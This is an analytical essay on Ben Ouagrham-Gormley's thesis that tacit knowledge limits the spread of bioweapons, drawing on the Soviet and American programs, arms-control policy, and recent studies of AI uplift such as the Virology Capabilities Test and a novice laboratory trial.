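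The American program also did well by some scientific measures. William Vogel describes the safety technology developed at Detrick as one of the program's major legacies for ordinary laboratories. These successes don't contradict Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who acknowledges the program's scientific progress in her subtitle. She judges the program an operational failure by what the military wanted from it, so it matters whether the military ever wanted much.

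### Too little knowledge or too little demand

In his book *American Biodefense* (2014), the political scientist Frank Smith argues that the armed services neglected biological threats because they think of war mainly in terms of bullets and explosives, and disease doesn't fit this picture. They also tended to lump biology with chemistry and left both to the Army's Chemical Corps, the successor to the Chemical Warfare Service. In her introduction to the roundtable, Eden recommends Smith's book as an explanation of why bioweapons generally had low priority in the United States.

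Smith's main subject, however, is defense against bioweapons, and an army could neglect vaccines and detectors while still wanting bombs. Berger also says that he inferred officials' intentions from documents without checking his findings with military and political experts from the 1950s through the 1980s, and that he paid too little attention to military medical institutes outside the Chemical Corps. His theory is a good reason to look at military attitudes, but it can't by itself explain what happened to the offensive program.

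Egert suggests a simpler version of the argument, that the program and military doctrine may have been mismatched from the start, but he does not develop it because it falls outside the book's analysis. Cross and Carus give it some support. They name Merck and Baldwin among the scientific advisers who promoted bioweapons programs in various countries, and say that such advisers rarely had more than vague ideas of how the weapons would be useful in war. Some programs therefore had to look for a military purpose after they had begun. Cross and Carus add that American officials used poorly sourced reports of German bioweapons work to justify a program they already favored.

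If the military had little use for biological weapons, better management at Detrick might have made them more reliable without making the military want them. Officers were already skeptical in the 1930s, before the United States had a bioweapons program, so the program's results can't have caused their initial doubts. By the time the program had produced much, the country also had nuclear weapons, which could cause mass casualties with far more predictable effects.

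But demand rose during the war, when the Chemical Warfare Service became interested enough to take over the whole program and planners expanded it quickly. Later dissatisfaction came partly from the weapons themselves. Hymans notes that living agents are fragile and don't suit the usual military methods of making and storing weapons. An officer who rejects an unreliable weapon is responding to a technical problem, even if the rejection then appears in the record as low demand.

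The two causes probably reinforced each other. Weak support interrupted the work, the interruptions slowed learning, and slow progress gave commanders little reason to offer more support. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework allows for this because it includes political priority as an outside factor. But the more low priority explains the result, the less the American case can show about how hard the knowledge was to acquire. A program with steady money and an eager customer would have been a better test.

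The way the program ended suggests that demand for the weapons was weak. Nixon renounced them in November 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, so the treaty did not force his decision, although Eden writes that signing it ended the program. William Vogel partly credits scientific critics of bioweapons, and Nixon said that the weapons could have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Presidents seldom give up a whole class of weapons that their generals consider essential. Still, Detrick's scientists had spent a quarter of a century trying to solve the problem of unpredictability that Nixon cited.

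## What the two cases imply about passing on expertise

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws the same lesson about the spread of bioweapons from both programs. People who obtain the written record of a weapon, and even a sample of the agent, may still be years away from making it. She argued this in the book, in her interview with Hear This Idea, and most recently in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (2026), an article that the biodefense newsletter Pandora Report (2026) listed as new in September 2026. Her reasoning has five steps:

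1. Documents leave out the tacit knowledge of the people who wrote them.
2. Skill with one agent does not carry over to another.
3. A team knows more than its members do.
4. Moving work to a new site means partly reinventing it.
5. Knowing what information people have therefore reveals little about what they can make, unless one also knows who they are and how they work.

### How far the two cases support her

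The Soviet handovers directly support her claims about documents and about moving work. The staff at Stepnogorsk were professionals in the same program as the weapon's designers and had strong reasons to succeed, but the documents still weren't enough. After the designers came to help, the plant made a different product.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same pattern in civilian science. Kathleen Vogel studied a New York laboratory that had synthesized a virus, where a visiting researcher from Belgium spent about a year learning one routine step. He mastered it but couldn't repeat it at home, possibly because of an unmeasured difference in local conditions. In the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, Egert cites a disputed experiment on H5N1 bird flu, for which the scientists spent ten years preparing and four years on the research, then published an eight-page article.

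The claim that skill doesn't carry over between agents has less support from the two programs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the podcast Hear This Idea that experience with anthrax is little help with plague. In her book she makes a weaker claim, that familiarity with one organism can make parts of the learning easier but can't replace trial and error. The weaker claim fits the American record better. The Americans filled bombs with half a dozen agents in 27 years, even though veterans said it took them about two decades to know their agents well. Either they learned several agents at once, or experience with one shortened the work on the next. Vector doesn't settle the question, because its virologists were moving from civilian to weapons work, not from one agent to another.

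Her claim about teams rests mostly on research into other organizations. Her interviews suggested that some Soviet institutes depended on communal knowledge and others on personal knowledge, but neither program provides a clean test, in which a team broke up and its members then failed separately. In her introduction to the roundtable, Eden describes work by Linda Argote and Paul Ingram, two scholars of organizational behavior on whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws. They found that individuals are easier to move between organizations than the networks connecting them to one another and to their tasks and tools.

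Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that information means little without someone who can use it, and her best examples are nuclear. Libya bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and a Chinese bomb design from a Pakistani smuggling network. It had nobody who could use the centrifuges, which were later found still in their crates. Soviet physicists, who were experts with a program already under way, received an American bomb design from the spy Klaus Fuchs. She says that even they saved no time, because they had to redo the American calculations and laboratory work before they could trust them. That seems too strong, because checking a result is usually quicker than producing one, and historians often credit the spying with saving the Soviets a year or two.

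In the interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes three kinds of people who might try to make a bioweapon. Those with no background in biology might never learn enough. Civilian biologists would start further along but might still need years. Former weapons scientists who had been away from the work for thirty years would be rusty, but would probably find it easier than the others. The Soviet and American cases are about experts. If experts struggled, novices attempting the same thing should struggle more, but the cases are weaker evidence about novices attempting something simpler.

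### Paying weapons scientists to stay together

Her views on aid to former Soviet scientists follow from the claim about teams. The main American effort, the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, first dealt with nuclear and chemical weapons and expanded to bioweapons institutes in the late 1990s. In the book she credits it with securing the institutes and their collections of pathogens. She objects to the research grants because they mostly kept old colleagues together on defensive work with many of the same agents, which preserved their communal knowledge. A team could later have moved abroad together, or Russia could have used it to restart its program.

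She also faulted the program for funding particular institutes, because scientists who left lost their support but kept their skills. She criticized its focus on the best-known weapons institutes, which risked neglecting others, such as the Soviet anti-plague network, whose staff might have been just as useful to a foreign government. She would have given scientists incentives to leave the field altogether.

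Her own evidence is a reason to be careful with this advice. At Stepnogorsk, visiting specialists were decisive for a plant that already had staff and equipment. Breaking up a team destroys what its members knew jointly, but it also leaves individual specialists looking for work, and a government with a half-built program might need only some of them. The choice depends partly on how fast unused skills fade. She told Hear This Idea that she had tried to measure the rate and found that it varied with the environment. Without a figure, it's hard to say whether the grants preserved dangerous knowledge for decades or merely slowed its loss.

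### The treaty and secret programs

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and many analysts think it made matters worse by pushing programs into secrecy, where they are harder to detect. In her reply to the roundtable, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts this but credits the treaty with a benefit, since secrecy also harms a program's science.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore wants inspections even if they never catch anyone in the act. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative*, she writes that the mere prospect of inspectors or police has led programs to stop work, move equipment and sometimes destroy documents and stocks, and cites Iraq, the Soviet Union and the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Programs lose knowledge as well as time with each interruption. Egert notes that Aum lost tacit knowledge when security worries made it move its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley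 defends export controls on similar grounds. A program that has to buy from many suppliers ends up with equipment that doesn't fit together, and needs more expertise to make it work.

The Soviet program fits this argument poorly. Secrecy may have made each scientist less productive, but Moscow greatly expanded the program after joining the treaty and employed far more of them. The American program disappointed its sponsors even though it never had to hide its existence. The treaty may have done more good by persuading governments not to start programs, but a study of five actual programs can't measure that effect.

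The three smaller programs were all secret and did much worse. By the book's figures, Iraq worked for twenty years and spent more than $80 million in the last five, South Africa spent over $30 million in twelve years, and Aum spent about $10 million in six. Their staffs were poorly suited to the work. Iraq's scientists included a cancer specialist, a dentist ran one of the South African facilities, and almost nobody in Aum's program knew any relevant biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames much of this on the preference for loyalty over competence in secret programs.

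The podcast's host asked what would happen if the next such group had a good manager. She replied that the need for loyalty would hold back even a program that began with competent scientists. She may be right, but we can't tell from three badly staffed programs how a well-staffed one would do. The Soviet Union did recruit good scientists for its secret program, and it was the only one of the four to produce working weapons, though it had decades of experience before the treaty.

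### Letting others waste their effort

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also wants governments to stop saying publicly that bioweapons are easy to make. Egert repeats her quotation from Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by publicly worrying that they were simple to produce. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, speculated that the American warnings were a trick to lure terrorists into a futile project.

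In the roundtable, Montgomery asked why, if these weapons are so difficult, hostile governments and groups shouldn't be left to waste their effort on them rather than turn to something more efficient. The attempt, he added, would also reveal their intentions. He recalled that in the late 1970s American officials knew Iran was studying the use of lasers to enrich uranium, but let it buy them because they had concluded that the method wouldn't work.

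Ben Ouagrham-Gormley firmly rejected the strategy of leaving seemingly hopeless programs alone. The weapons are illegal, and tolerating attempts to build them would amount to encouraging them. The strategy also works only if the goal is unattainable, and the United States and the Soviet Union had both achieved it. Leaving a program alone gives its staff the stability and continuity they need to learn. Finally, American intelligence has a poor record of judging bioweapons programs, so officials might not notice if a hopeless program became viable.

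Her reply is convincing, and it also shows the limits of her claim. The barriers she describes slow people down and often defeat them, but people can overcome them with enough undisturbed time. Her book therefore doesn't give governments a reason to relax.

### What she has said about AI

She made her remarks on AI at two different times. George Mason University announced the podcast interview in January 2024, but she probably recorded it in 2023, because she dates an experiment published in 2022 to the year before the interview. In that experiment, scientists at a drug-design company asked their software for toxic molecules instead of medicines, and it proposed tens of thousands. She pointed out that the scientists hadn't made any of them. Drug companies know how far an idea on paper is from a product, because a promising drug can fail after fifteen years of work.

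She also insisted that nobody can judge a tool without knowing who will use it. New laboratory equipment creates new problems, and an inexperienced user can't tell whether an error came from the machine or from the person using it. She raised the same concern about ChatGPT. When a nuclear weapons expert asked it about his own career, it produced plausible but invented quotations and testimony to Congress that he had never given. He could spot the errors because he was the subject, but someone asking about an unfamiliar field could waste months on bad advice.

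The host then proposed a harder case, an automated assistant that could look at a scientist's cells and assess whether they were healthy. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that software could capture that kind of skill and thought a human would always be needed somewhere. She would worry more about a technology that made living agents behave predictably, because it would remove a difficulty peculiar to biology. She didn't rule out AI contributing to a bioweapon, but she wanted analysts to estimate how much a tool would help instead of assuming it would do either nothing or everything. She agreed that even ten percent would be a lot.

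By 2026, language models, the systems behind chatbots, had become far more capable, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depended less on their mistakes. She still writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative* that AI-generated instructions can contain serious errors that a beginner would miss. But even perfect instructions, she adds, would be explicit knowledge, which doesn't give anyone laboratory skill or the ability to adapt to local conditions. Experts could use AI to diagnose problems, though they would still have to test its answers in the laboratory. She also criticizes studies that look only at how AI might help someone design an agent, because making a weapon involves many later stages that each need their own specialists. She wants researchers to observe scientists using AI in real experiments before governments write rules for it.

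A language model may be more than another document, though. The plant at Stepnogorsk first had 400 pages to work from, and then colleagues who could answer questions. A model can do part of what those colleagues did, because it can answer questions and suggest what went wrong. But it can't guide someone's hands, and it never worked in the original laboratory. How much it helps depends on how much of the missing knowledge people could put into words if someone asked the right question. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge can be put into words this way, but thinks her critics assume that all of it can.

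### Whether the old barriers will last

Her critics also doubt that much can be learned about modern biology from programs that ended in 1969 and 1992. In the roundtable, she did not directly answer Montgomery's objection that such a troubled program is a poor test of genetic engineering. Her reply to Hymans strengthens that objection, because in it she blames the failure of the engineered weapons on political interference, fragmentation, secrecy and bad management. If those were the causes, the failure is weak evidence about the science.

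Eden asked whether the argument would still hold after CRISPR, a gene-editing method that arrived as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing the book. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered on Hear This Idea that people had made alarming predictions about CRISPR too, and that ten years later scientists were still learning how it worked. That is a fair point about the speed of change, but a technology that develops slowly can still eventually remove a barrier.

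AI has already produced biological designs that work outside the computer. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange told the podcast 80,000 Hours that scientists had used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and had then built the viruses. Some performed better than the best known natural ones. This weakens Ouagrham-Gormley's complaint that AI's ideas remain on paper, but it doesn't refute her point about users, because experienced scientists built the viruses.

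The sharpest recent criticism of her position comes from Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), they argue that the simplest misuse of biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience for protection. Part of the disagreement is about what the attacker wants. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains why weapons that can cause mass casualties are difficult to make, and someone with a smaller aim wouldn't face every obstacle that the superpowers faced. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, is closer to her view and argues that laboratory skill depends on muscle memory and other senses that people learn from a mentor and that current AI training misses. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes a position in between,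 that AI may erode the tacit knowledge barrier without transforming the threat.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the research organization RAND challenged the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier. They argued that people can put much supposedly tacit knowledge into words, and pointed to amateurs who had taught themselves difficult technical tasks, including a Norwegian terrorist who made explosives. They also judged that three chatbots from 2024 could accurately guide a user through demanding laboratory work. But making explosives doesn't involve handling living organisms, and Brent and McKelvey assessed the chatbots' text without having anyone follow it in a laboratory.

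Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's model o3 scored about 44 percent. If tacit knowledge were never written down, a model trained largely on text shouldn't have done so well.

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and the internet and others with the internet alone. About 5 percent of those with the models completed the core tasks, against about 7 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

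The trial is the better evidence for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument because it measured hands-on laboratory work. In the trial, good answers didn't turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers in one summer. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real benefit, and the models it used are now more than a year old. It also tested individuals on early laboratory work, whereas the Soviet and American programs had some of their worst trouble later, when large teams had to turn a laboratory result into something they could produce reliably.
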